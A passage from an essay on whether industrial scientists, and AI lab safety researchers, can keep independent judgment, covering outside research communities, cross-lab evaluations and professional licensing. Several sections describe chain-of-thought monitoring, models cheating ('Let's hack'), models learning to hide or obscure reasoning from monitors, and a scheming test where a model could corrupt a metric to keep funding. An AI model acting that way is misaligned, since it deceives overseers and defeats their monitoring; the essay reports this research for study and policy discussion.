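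In 1981, Tuma and Grimes divided 19 statements into five factors, which Harr lists as professional commitment, commitment to organizational goals, organizational immobility, concern with advancement and external orientation. The division is helpful because it separates attitudes that the words "cosmopolitan" and "local" combine. Wanting the firm to succeed is different from being unlikely to leave it. Professional commitment is also different from external orientation, much as Wang and Armstrong's objection to the professional scale would suggest.

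The number of dimensions ranges from two to six, depending partly on how many different things the researchers asked about. Five statements about the profession and five about the employer were unlikely to reveal the concern with advancement that Tuma and Grimes found. The results are more consistent in showing that one number cannot describe both loyalties, and even Gouldner's own six factors suggest this.

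It also matters who was surveyed. Carr (1998), in *A Study of Local-Cosmopolitan Orientation with a University Support Staff*, found strong support for a combined orientation among 527 support staff supervisors at a university, but few of them would have had to choose, as scientists do, between publishing their results and keeping them secret. Grimes and Berger (1970) complained that many samples mixed people with very different jobs. They thought that asking why some engineers are more cosmopolitan than others was more useful than asking whether engineers are more local than scientists. For the packaging chemist, the relevant comparison would be with other chemists at similar firms.

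### How different industry is

Glaser had doubts about industry because he believed that companies and scientists want different things. Sauermann and Stephan (2010), in *Twins or Strangers?*, tested how much industrial and academic science differed. They used a 2003 survey by the US National Science Foundation in which scientists in companies and universities answered the same questions. Their sample was 5,018 life and physical scientists with doctorates who were active in research, 1,831 of them in industry.

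| | Industry | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly basic research | 6% | 70% |
| Mainly applied research | 58% | 28% |
| Mainly development | 36% | 2% |
| "Very satisfied" with independence | 51% | 78% |
| Consider independence "very important" | 61% | 81% |
| Published at least one article in five years | 62% | 92% |
| Applied for at least one patent in five years | 50% | 16% |

Glaser was right about the work itself, since hardly any industrial scientists were doing mainly basic research, but ten times as many had published. Firms that did little research for its own sake still let most of their scientists take some part in the wider scientific community, and about half of the scientists were very satisfied with their independence. The published version of the study, *Conflicting Logics?*, concludes that accounts of industry and universities as having conflicting rules and values tend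 to overstate the differences between them and ignore important variation within each sector. Many of the gaps between the two sectors were smaller in the life sciences than in the physical sciences, so a biologist at a drug company may have a quite different experience from a chemist at a firm that makes plastic film.

The survey did not measure loyalty, so these figures do not bear directly on it. The survey also set a low threshold for publishing. It counted a scientist as publishing if a journal had accepted one article with her name on it in five years, and the average was 3.5 articles in industry and 12 in universities. A firm's scientists could easily publish that much while the firm held back the results that mattered most to outsiders.

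If scientists want different amounts of freedom, their satisfaction is a poor measure of how much they have. Sauermann and Stephan recognized this problem and planned to control for how much scientists valued independence. They also cited a survey by Roach and Sauermann in which graduate students who planned research careers in industry cared less about independence and publishing than students who preferred universities. Industrial laboratories may therefore be harmonious partly because scientists who care less about these things choose to work there.

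Another finding limits how much shared goals can explain. Whether scientists did basic or applied research explained only part of the difference in patenting and publishing between the sectors. Something else about the employer, perhaps its rules or customs, also mattered, so two scientists doing the same kind of research could have different chances of publishing it because of where they worked.

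### An AI lab with a safety mission

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their purpose as making advanced AI safe or beneficial for humanity. Safety researchers want much the same thing, so on paper these companies meet Glaser's requirement of shared goals better than the packaging firm does. Much safety research is applied, but that should not matter. Glaser had basic research in mind because he took it to be the purpose of science, but his argument depends only on the employer and the discipline having the same goal. Safety researchers are plausibly highly motivated too, since people who worry about harm from AI have an obvious reason to seek jobs at these companies.

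At the medical organization, though, Glaser could describe more than a statement of purpose, because a board there read people's papers before promoting them. The equivalent at an AI lab would be evidence that researchers advance by doing work that safety researchers elsewhere respect, even when that work delays a product. A lab could have the same mission statement whether or not it promoted people for such work.

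A company's goals may also match those of science on one project and conflict with them on the next. Suppose a safety researcher finds a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably. Her field gets a useful method and the company gets a better product. If she instead finds that a model already on sale sometimes conceals its errors from users, other safety researchers would want to know immediately, while the company has customers to reassure and may suspect that its competitors' models have the same fault. Both projects serve the mission. In Glaser's scheme, an organization's goals either fit those of science or conflict with them, so the scheme does not easily describe a company where the fit depends on what the research finds.

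The medical researchers were uneasy at the prospect of a second official goal, and an AI lab that sells its models already has one. If commercial aims became more important, Glaser's hypotheses imply that some of the most committed safety researchers would turn to the outside community, while others would come to prefer problems that help the product. Resignations alone would be a poor test, because AI researchers also leave for money or to start companies. A better test would be whether those who left had been more committed to safety research than those who stayed, and whether those who stayed had changed their minds about which problems were important.

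A more serious difficulty in applying Glaser's study to independent judgment is that the people he studied had little to disagree with their employer about. Their loyalty to both profession and employer does not show what they would have done if the director had asked them to withhold a finding. A shared mission could even make it harder for a safety researcher to notice a disagreement. If she believes the world is safer when her company stays ahead of its rivals, a commercial reason for delaying a paper can look to her like a safety reason. She would be sincere, and would probably score high on both commitments.

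## The view that an outside research community protects judgment

On one view, regular dealings with people who share a scientist's discipline but not her employer keep her judgment independent, because they are more likely than she is to notice when a commercial reason is being treated as a scientific one. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue for this from experience in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They are safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, for a "breach of trust" according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They write that safety staff see risks before anyone else and depend on outside experts to work out how to deal with them, and they call the freedom to do this "an essential safety mechanism".

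They had an obvious interest in saying that outside ties protect independent judgment. The claim is also hard to test as stated, because "outside ties" covers several different things, each of which would protect a different part of that judgment.

### How outside ties could protect a scientist

The packaging chemist gains by softening her conclusion if she cares only about her managers' opinion, but wanting the respect of chemists elsewhere gives her a reason not to. Wanting that respect mainly helps her form an honest view. It helps her less in stating that view, since people tend to say what the group with power over them wants to hear, and outside chemists never see her internal memos. Researchers could test for this effect by giving industrial chemists identical data, telling half of them that it concerned their own firm's film and half that it concerned a competitor's. Most would probably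 judge their own firm's film more kindly, but the difference should be smaller among those who care more about opinion outside the firm.

Even if the chemist didn't care what other chemists thought, she could still have standards that did not come from her employer. She learned in graduate school how to design a migration test, and her managers can't change what counts as a sound one. These standards protect her view and help her argue for it to a manager trained in chemistry, who learned them too. If scientists rely on these standards, those at competing firms should reach the same verdict on the same evidence, even when that verdict is bad for their own firm. Agreement is weak evidence of this when the verdict suits all the firms, since firms in the same business often want the same thing.

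Merton thought fraud was rare in science because experts can check one another's results. A chemist who expects a university laboratory to repeat her measurements will take more care over them. Checking can also give her view more weight with managers, who can dismiss one employee's result as a fluke more easily than a result that two other laboratories have confirmed. But those laboratories need samples, and they can't buy a film that is not yet on sale. The most convincing sign of effective checking would be an unwelcome outside finding, followed by a correction or a change to the product. If every check came out in the company's favor, the product might be good, or the checkers might have had too little access to find a fault.

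Scientists also get news from outside contacts. Suppose the chemist hears at a conference that another laboratory has found the same softening agent in cheese and will publish next spring. She can be more confident in her own result and warn her managers that the problem will become public whatever they decide. If this happens often, employees with many outside contacts should raise problems earlier than equally able colleagues without them. Employers have some reason to be wary, because employees can also reveal the firm's secrets in these conversations.

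A published record protects the chemist in a different way, since any future employer can read it. She can speak more plainly if losing her job would not end her career, and managers who want to keep her may listen more carefully. One would expect well-known scientists to object more often than obscure ones with the same doubts, and to find comparable work if they have to leave. However, she needs the firm's permission to publish, so the firm has some control over how independent of it she can become.

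Outside ties seem likely to help scientists most in forming a view and least in getting the firm to act on it. Colleagues elsewhere can tell the chemist that she is right, but they have no say in whether the firm sells the film.

### The AI safety research community

Safety researchers at AI labs have an outside community of this kind. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) draws on earlier work by Ahmed and colleagues to describe an "epistemic community" whose members share a concern with catastrophic risk and a set of methods, and have overlapping funding sources. It developed mainly outside universities and has its own terminology, and Silva considers it insular.

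Much of the community's discussion takes place online. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), for example, summarized a new training method on LessWrong, a public forum where researchers post and criticize work in addition to or instead of publishing in journals. Newcomers often enter through training programs. MATS, one of the best known, pairs them with mentors from the labs and from nonprofit groups. A fellowship at another organization, Black in AI Safety & Ethics, supported Silva's study. Researchers from different employers also meet at workshops, many attached to the large machine-learning conferences.

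The community also includes organizations that test the labs' models. METR and Apollo Research are independent groups, while the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government. AISI tested three Anthropic models, including a preview version, for attempts to sabotage research and found none. It added that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when confident of success. Staff move between these organizations and the labs. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic and AISI, Wang worked at AISI, and Balesni worked at Apollo.

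Published safety research has grown quickly. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences also grew, but the share of papers on safety still rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent. The totals are approximate. Where a second model's labels differed from the original ones, a human reader agreed with the original in 73 percent of cases. Such errors are unlikely to account for a 38-fold increase.

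A larger literature does not necessarily mean more checking of companies. Of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years, 72 percent were on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), attacks on models to expose weaknesses, or training methods for alignment. Only 13 were mainly about auditing and third-party evaluation, and fewer than 1 percent drew on evidence from deployed systems. The count understates this work because it leaves out forum posts and evaluators' own reports, where much of the checking appears. Still, most of the growth has been in research that a lab could welcome without having its claims questioned.

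Silva mainly criticizes the community for what it overlooks. Only 8 of the safety papers mention race, and about 11 percent mention any harm to people or social groups. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the study classifies most work on discrimination as AI ethics rather than safety. But Silva took that definition of safety from the leading developers' risk policies and the field's research agendas. If the labs and their outside colleagues agree on what counts as a safety problem, the colleagues will rarely challenge a lab about anything else. A safety researcher may then have a large outside audience whose standards differ little from her employer's.

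### A joint warning about unreadable reasoning

In July 2025 researchers from rival labs took a common position on a technical question that affected all their employers. Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this text offers a chance to catch misbehavior early. Models about to cheat on a task have sometimes written "Let's hack", and a second AI system can read the text and flag suspicious plans.

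On hard tasks, a model may have to reveal some of its reasoning. Nearly all leading models have used a design called the transformer, in which information passes upward through a stack of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only through the text the model has written, so a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning without needing to, which is useful but less dependable. In either case, the incriminating part of the reasoning may never appear in the text.

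Developers could lose this visibility without meaning to. If they reward a model only for correct answers, its writing may drift from readable English. If they train the reasoning itself to look acceptable, the model may continue to misbehave but stop writing about it. New designs may let models do more of their reasoning without text. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in each model's accompanying document, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version.

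The employers of the 41 authors show how widely the position was shared:

| Employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
| OpenAI | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Other companies (Meta, Amazon, Scale AI, Magic) | 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 6 |
| Independent research groups and universities | 9 |

The two lead authors worked at AISI and Apollo, and the three senior authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This is good evidence that safety researchers at competing employers share standards. Following the recommendations could also mean giving up a cheaper or more capable design that reasons without text.

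The position paper shows that employees could state a view that some of their executives shared, but it is weaker evidence that they could have defied their employers. One of the authors was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so his junior colleagues were hardly rebelling by signing. In a note, the authors say that the views are their own and not necessarily those of their institutions. Their recommendations leave every decision to the developers, and they accept that a company might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in a model's behavior. A lab might even welcome a monitorability standard if it restrained competitors equally.

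Some of the authors took up the proposed work themselves. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Scott Emmons and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind with two others, offers inexpensive measures of whether a chain of thought is readable and whether it covers the reasoning behind the answer. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of how well models can control what they write in their chains of thought and found, reassuringly, that they struggle to do so.

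A later OpenAI paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November with Pachocki among its authors, examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write. Some design changes made models better at reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. The paper concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Three weeks later, AISI, an outside body with access to unreleased models, reported a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in its tests of models before release. Together, the two papers are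 stronger evidence of common standards than the original paper, because OpenAI had published an inconvenient conclusion about the direction of its own technology.

It is harder to establish whether those standards affect what a company builds. In September 2026 the press reported that OpenAI's model Astra used "recurrent depth", a design that passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Korbak and colleagues had cited research on that technique a year earlier when they warned about new designs. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported concern that Astra was a step toward opaque reasoning, as well as Pachocki's assurance that OpenAI was committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that people on different sides of the argument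 had co-written the 2025 paper.

Critics could therefore hold OpenAI's chief scientist to a standard he had signed. But they were arguing about a model OpenAI had already built. Only a case in which OpenAI gave up or changed a promising design to keep the model's reasoning readable would show that the standard affected the company's decisions. Constantin adds that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers turns the reporting the authors had requested into a filing to the EU's AI Office. That gives the standard some force independent of an employer's goodwill.

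### Two labs test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, in what Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* calls a pilot. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all already available to the public. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI published its half of the results in August as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025).

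In one set of tests, OpenAI checked for scheming, which included lying and deliberately doing badly to avoid a penalty. It put each model in 13 simulated situations and ran each situation 100 times. In one, a model had to revise a program that measured success rates, and the model's research funding would end if the measured rate exceeded a limit. The true rate was above the limit, so the model had a reason to introduce errors. OpenAI found almost no overall difference between the two companies' models, but acknowledged that a strict comparison was impossible because it had developed most of the situations by looking for failures in its own smaller models.

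In a report quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic explained that no single team could explore all the useful ideas for evaluations, which gave it a practical reason to want another laboratory's tests. In its own tests, Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini would give simulated users detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes encouraged users in harmful decisions.

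Criticizing a competitor takes little independence, since an employer has no reason to object. Publishing results that favor the competitor is better evidence of independence. OpenAI reported that Claude did best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test of resistance to manipulation, OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes and concluded that Claude had done about as well as o3. A company interested only in winning could have left the mistakes uncorrected. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. Researchers at both labs were evidently willing to apply their standards when a rival benefited, and their employers let them publish the results.

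These concessions required little sacrifice, however. They concerned models that customers could already test, and OpenAI had launched their successor, GPT-5, before the results appeared. OpenAI said that GPT-5 did better on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had found, and that these weaknesses generally matched its existing research priorities. It may well have been working on them already, in which case the exercise is not evidence that an outside finding changed its plans. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying a model because a rival's researchers had found a serious fault in it.

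The exercise also depended on cooperation between companies that had other reasons to quarrel. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from using Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, after OpenAI's programmers reportedly used Claude while building new GPT models. The dispute was not about safety testing, but it showed that a lab can decide which competitors use its models.

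## The view that only enforceable professional powers give employees leverage

Outside colleagues have no power over a scientist's employer, and skeptics think this matters more than any help those colleagues can give her. They believe that a professional norm binds a company only when the profession can punish violations, and that other scientists' disapproval rarely does a company much harm. If chemists elsewhere found out that the packaging firm had kept quiet about a faulty test, they would think less of the firm, but it would continue to sell the film.

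Employers can also replace people who object. If the chemist refuses to write a safety assessment that relies on the test, the firm has to find another author. It loses almost nothing if a colleague will write it that afternoon, even if every chemist in the country privately agrees with her. The colleague risks his job by refusing and very little by agreeing. If he needed a licence to practise, he could lose it, and his career, by agreeing.

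Employees who are hard to replace have some leverage without a licence. La Porte suggested that managers of large laboratories relax their usual methods because they depend on their scientists. But a scientist has this leverage only while she is hard to replace, and she can use it to bargain for a higher salary as easily as for higher standards. It also doesn't protect colleagues who are easier to replace.

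### How a licence works

A professional licence is based on reserved tasks, which only licence holders may legally perform. Without them, a profession's rules bind only the people who choose to join. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University who wants to license AI engineers, describes what the established professions have added to these reserved tasks.

Licensed professionals owe a personal duty to people who never hired them. Some third parties can sue them for malpractice, and they cannot disclaim that liability by contract. Judges and juries measure their conduct against customary care, meaning what competent members of the profession do, so other experts largely decide whether they did wrong.

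The profession also disciplines its members. In medicine, state boards investigate complaints and hold hearings. They can reprimand or fine a doctor, require more training, restrict her practice, or suspend or revoke her licence. A doctor who loses her licence can't practise at another hospital in the state.

Together these powers let a professional refuse an order, and the employer cannot get around the refusal by hiring someone unlicensed. In Sharma's example, a hospital wants a physician to see twice as many patients a day. If that would mean malpractice, she can refuse, and any physician the hospital hired in her place would answer to the same board. Hospitals usually pay for their doctors' malpractice insurance, so managers also have a financial reason not to insist.

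These powers mainly give a professional's judgment influence over what the employer does. If the law required a licensed chemist to certify food packaging, a packaging firm would need a signature from its chemist or from someone else bound by the same obligations. She could refuse to certify a packaging film and still have no right to publish her measurements. Whether a licence helps her share her findings depends on her profession's code. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new medical knowledge for personal gain, while lawyers have a strict duty to keep their clients' secrets.

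### Company lawyers

Much like an industrial scientist, a lawyer on a company's staff has one organization that pays her whole salary and controls her promotion. Her duties toward it follow state rules, many based on the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023). Under this model rule, her client is the organization, and the managers who instruct her only represent it.

If a company's lawyer knows that someone in the company is breaking the law in a matter she is working on, and that this is likely to injure the company substantially, she must act in the company's best interest. Normally she has to take the matter to a higher authority, if necessary the highest one that can act for the company, usually the board of directors. If the board persists in a clear violation or fails to deal with it in time, she may reveal confidential information to outsiders. She may do so only if she reasonably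 believes that substantial injury to the company is reasonably certain, and she may reveal only as much as she thinks necessary to prevent it. If she believes the company fired her for following these steps, she must make sure the board learns of her dismissal.

Lawyers for companies with publicly traded securities have a further duty under federal law. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to set minimum standards for them. The SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003) lays out a sequence:

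1. A lawyer who becomes aware of credible evidence of a material violation reports it to the company's chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive.
2. The chief legal officer looks into it and, unless he reasonably believes that there is no violation, takes reasonable steps to make the company respond appropriately.
3. If the lawyer does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she reports to the board's audit committee, to a committee of independent directors, or to the whole board.

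A lawyer may go straight to the directors if reporting to the executives would be futile. A junior lawyer can satisfy the rule by telling her supervisor, who then takes over the duty. The SEC can censure a lawyer who breaks the rule or bar her from practicing before the agency.

The SEC had also proposed requiring lawyers to notify it in some cases when they withdrew from representing a company, known as "noisy withdrawal". The final rule omitted this duty, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Under Attorney Conduct Provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley* (2003). A lawyer may tell the SEC without the company's consent, for instance to prevent a violation that would do serious financial harm to investors, but is not required to. States also differ on disclosure outside the company. According to the D.C. Bar, the District of Columbia's version of Rule 1.13 omits the model rule's wider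 permission to disclose.

Under these rules, a lawyer who goes over her manager's head can truthfully say she had no choice, which is less provocative than telling him she has decided he is wrong. Outside colleagues cannot give a chemist that justification. The lawyer's duty to report also brings the problem to people with the authority to fix it, although they may ignore it.

But the duties apply only to illegal conduct. The softening agent in the packaging film is within the legal limit, so the firm's lawyer would probably have nothing to report. Disclosure under Rule 1.13 is also meant to protect the company from injury. When the danger is to the public, a lawyer has to rely on a separate confidentiality rule, which permits disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

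A licence does not ensure that a lawyer forms an independent view. Simon (2016), in *Duties to Organizational Clients*, criticizes the "Managerialist Fallacy", which leads lawyers to treat a company's senior managers as if they were the company. A lawyer who makes this mistake may sincerely see no conflict between her duty and her manager's wishes. Simon considers Rule 1.13 irrelevant at best. Professionals who have a duty to object may also fail to do so, which is why surveys of lawyers' and accountants' conduct are important.

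### Engineers and the industrial exemption

Engineering shows most clearly how a signature can give an employee power, and how legislators can take that power away. A licensed professional engineer has a seal, which she applies to a design to show that she accepts responsibility for it. For buildings, roads and similar projects, the people behind a design often have to submit it to a state agency with a seal on it. Only the engineer who authorizes the submission needs a licence, however many others worked on the design, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson explain in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*

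An engineer who seals a design takes on broad responsibility. In 1981 a walkway in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. Sharma recounts that the main civil engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that the engineer in charge of that part would catch any mistakes. He later argued that each engineer was responsible for his own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. That engineer has a strong reason to check other people's work, and a client in a hurry can't simply give the drawings to someone without a seal.

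Most engineers who work for manufacturers have no such power, because what American engineers call the industrial exemption lets them work without a licence. The details vary by state, but Florida, for example, exempts full-time employees of a company that is not an engineering firm if they only design, make or service its manufactured products. It has separate exemptions for utilities and for defense and aerospace companies. An engineer who designed the packaging firm's machinery would normally need no licence, so the firm could give her work to anyone it thought competent.

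The exemption came from a political bargain. Bracken, a former chair of Florida's engineering board, cites the legal scholar Paul Spinden's account of its origin. Around 1940, as licensing laws spread, leaders of industrial firms and utilities asked legislators to exempt their employees instead of repealing the laws. They argued that the public needed no further protection if the company took responsibility for its engineers' work and paid for their negligence. *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions* (Golden, 2017) reports a similar view, that the exemption was needed to get licensing laws passed. Golden was then the executive director of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which wants to phase out the exemption.

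The companies make a serious argument that a manufacturer that has to pay for the harm its products do has a reason to listen to its engineers, so they don't need a veto. Liability works best when harm is quick and easy to trace, as when a ladder breaks, and less well for the packaging film. If the softening agent damages health at all, it may do so over decades, and a patient could hardly prove which wrapper was responsible. A disaster may also cause more harm than the company can pay for.

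Engineers disagree about the exemption. ASME (2014), the American mechanical engineers' society, supported it, partly because engineers had so much trouble getting one state to recognize another's licence. It offered to reconsider its support if most state boards made recognition easier. Lawmakers have sometimes extended the exemption. NSPE's *South Carolina PEs Push Back Against Industrial Exemption Bill* (2013) describes a new exemption for engineering services on airplanes. Professional engineers had lobbied to keep it from covering every manufacturer.

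Regulators have also added certification requirements after disasters. Golden notes that, after the Deepwater Horizon oil well blew out in 2010, new federal safety rules required a professional engineer to certify certain changes to the cementing and casing of wells. A regulator can therefore restore engineers' power to refuse to sign off on one dangerous task without licensing everyone in an industry.

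The exemption affects who gets licensed. Knight and Leveson reported that in 2001 about 40 percent of civil engineers had a licence, compared with 10 percent of electrical engineers. Civil engineers design much of what states require a licensed engineer to approve, while electrical engineers more often work for companies that make products. Golden adds that the vast majority of engineers in industry get no encouragement from their employers to seek a licence. Employers have reason not to encourage it, since a licence would cost them money and make the engineer harder to overrule.

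### The attempt to license software engineers

Software was the nearest precedent for AI, and the American attempt to license software engineers failed. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognized software engineering as a field it would license. The board asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help prepare the examinations.

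The case for licensing software engineers was straightforward. Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, pointed out that software had replaced mechanical and electronic parts in medical devices, factories and aircraft, and that engineers used it to design other critical products. If the public needed protection from incompetent engineers, it presumably needed it from incompetent programmers too.

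ACM, the largest society of computer scientists, opposed licensing in May 1999 as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A license would suggest to the public that its holder could produce dependable software, and ACM did not think anyone knew how to ensure that. In June 2000 it withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. A professional society thus helped to defeat powers that might have strengthened its own members against their employers.

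Before it withdrew, ACM had set up a task force, chaired by Knight and Leveson, to examine licensing for people who work on safety-critical software, such as the programs in medical implants. The task force unanimously advised against licensing, partly for practical reasons. Every candidate had to pass a general engineering examination covering subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and studying these would take time away from computer science. The questions had to be multiple choice because candidates had gone to court over subjective grading, and the task force doubted that this format could test the relevant skill. The examination was typically revised on a three-year cycle, which was too slow for the field.

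Knight and Leveson had two deeper objections to licensing. Experts had not agreed on a comprehensive body of knowledge for safety-critical software, so an examiner could not say what a competent person must know. The industrial exemption would also have excused almost everyone who wrote such software, because they worked for companies, while consultants and teachers would still have needed a licence.

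Texas's experience with licensing supported them. Two computer science professors reviewed its first four years in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* and found practically no effect, good or bad. No student had asked them about licensing, and their graduates in the Texas software industry confirmed that it was basically invisible. The professors, who had opposed licensing from the start, were relieved.

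Licensing advocates tried again with a national software engineering examination, which NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE organizations developed. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state licensing boards had written in support. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which sets engineering examinations for the states, first offered the examination in 2013. It attracted 81 candidates in five sittings, and NCEES discontinued it after April 2019.

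Software engineers can still take the computer engineering examination. In the year to September 2025, 21 people took it for the first time, compared with 3,677 for the transportation engineering examination, according to NCEES's *Squared* (2026). American states had 537,991 resident engineering licensees that year, so licensing was not disappearing from engineering as a whole.

The exemption probably explains more of the low numbers than the examinations do. Most software engineers could do the same work for the same employer with or without a licence, so they had little reason to spend years earning one. A voluntary licence gives employees no leverage, since the employer can always turn to someone who doesn't have it. The examinations may also have contributed, since IEEE-USA InSight mentions that many competent software engineers had not studied what the general engineering examination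 required. But electrical engineers had studied it, and few of them were licensed either.

### AI research and proposals to license it

AI researchers have none of these powers. No American law requires people to hold a professional license to train, test or release a model. If a safety researcher refuses to approve one, her employer may lawfully ask someone else, and no board can bar that person from the field. A lab can create its own sign-off procedure, but it can also change it when a deadline approaches.

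| | Company lawyer | Engineer who seals a public building | Exempt company engineer | AI safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reserved task** | Practicing law | Authorizing the design | None | None |
| **Personal duty that comes with the licence** | To the client organization, with limited permission to disclose | To the public | None | None |
| **Who can remove the person from the field** | State disciplinary authorities | State licensing board | Nobody | Nobody |
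| **Can the employer use someone unlicensed?** | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Sharma proposes to fill all of these gaps for commercial AI. Engineers would need a licence to build AI products for sale. A federal board would define the profession's scope, set technical and ethical standards with professional associations, and punish people who broke them. The person who gave final approval to a product would be responsible for everything that went into it, from data selection to testing, much like the engineer with the seal. If the profession decided that releasing the most capable models for anyone to download was against the public interest, Meta could not order its engineers to release them that way.

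She also expects licensing to help engineers share information about serious risks with people at other companies, because they could cite the profession's need for common standards when they asked to do so. In this respect the licence she has in mind would resemble a doctor's more than a lawyer's, and it could protect the kind of discussion that safety researchers now hold informally.

Sharma's proposal has a gap for research scientists. She would exempt people who explore the technology in research laboratories because, she argues, they are not building anything for the public, just as a medical researcher is not treating patients. She leaves it to the board to decide whether testing a model counts as engineering. But at an AI lab, the same team may study a model one month and help decide on its release the next. If the board excluded research and testing, the people most likely to find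 a danger would have no licence to lose and no protected right to refuse, and would depend on a licensed colleague in the product division to refuse for them.

Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI* reports that her paper was mentioned to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Others prefer a pledge, such as the "Hinton Oath" that TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* imagines young engineers taking at a ceremony like the one for new doctors. An oath might strengthen a person's professional commitment, but an employer can still give the work to someone who never took the oath or who understands it differently.

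### Objections to licensing AI engineers

ACM complained that nobody had settled what a competent software practitioner must know, and the complaint applies at least as strongly to AI. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has considered malpractice liability for software developers, doubts that courts should apply a professional standard of care to AI engineers, because the field is young and has no consensus on standards. Sharma replies that this is a reason to create a profession. Doctors do not always know why their drugs work, and accountants had to improvise when cryptocurrency appeared. Incomplete standards can still prohibit the worst practices, and she thinks having to write them would make the field mature faster.

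Her reply works for plain incompetence, such as testing a medical program on the data used to train it, but it works less well for the disputes that matter most to safety researchers. Customary care protects any approach that a responsible group of experts supports, even if that group is a minority. Suppose some respected researchers consider it reckless to release a model that reasons without readable text, while others consider it acceptable with other safeguards. An engineer could refuse or agree to release it and be within the profession's standards either way. The employer could then replace an engineer who refused with one who agreed, and the licence would make no difference unless most of the profession considered the release unacceptable.

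Licensing also keeps people out, sometimes for no good reason. Sharma acknowledges that nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations and that states, on average, require cosmetologists to train for ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. She argues that even severe critics accept licensing where customers can't judge the quality of a service, as with AI. The Rice professors worried that a licensing requirement would stop leading researchers without licences from advising companies. People enter AI safety through fellowships and informal training as well as degrees, so a demanding licence could exclude some of the outsiders best able to find fault with the labs.

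The people who control a licensing board may use it for their own benefit. The Goldwater Institute (2017), a think tank that campaigns against regulation, describes boards that consist entirely of members of the profession and can impose heavy fines. It cites a 2015 Supreme Court case about North Carolina's dental board, which had tried to shut down teeth-whitening businesses that competed with dentists. The court warned of the risk of "self-dealing" when active members of a market control its regulator.

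In AI the danger might come from employers, because a small number of companies employ many of the leading engineers. A board of practitioners could easily be made up of those companies' staff, who would decide which objections to their employers were professional. Sharma would give non-practitioners as many seats as practitioners, have a separate agency enforce the standards, and rely on antitrust law to restrain the board. These measures would probably help, but she also reports that state medical boards lack the money and staff to monitor doctors properly. If an AI board rarely punished anyone, managers would soon notice, and they would not be very convinced by an engineer who warned that she could lose her licence for following an order.

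### Whistleblower laws

A whistleblower law protects an employee who reports a danger but gives her no power to stop it. Such a law does not require a licensing board or agreement about what an engineer must know. California already has one for AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest models.

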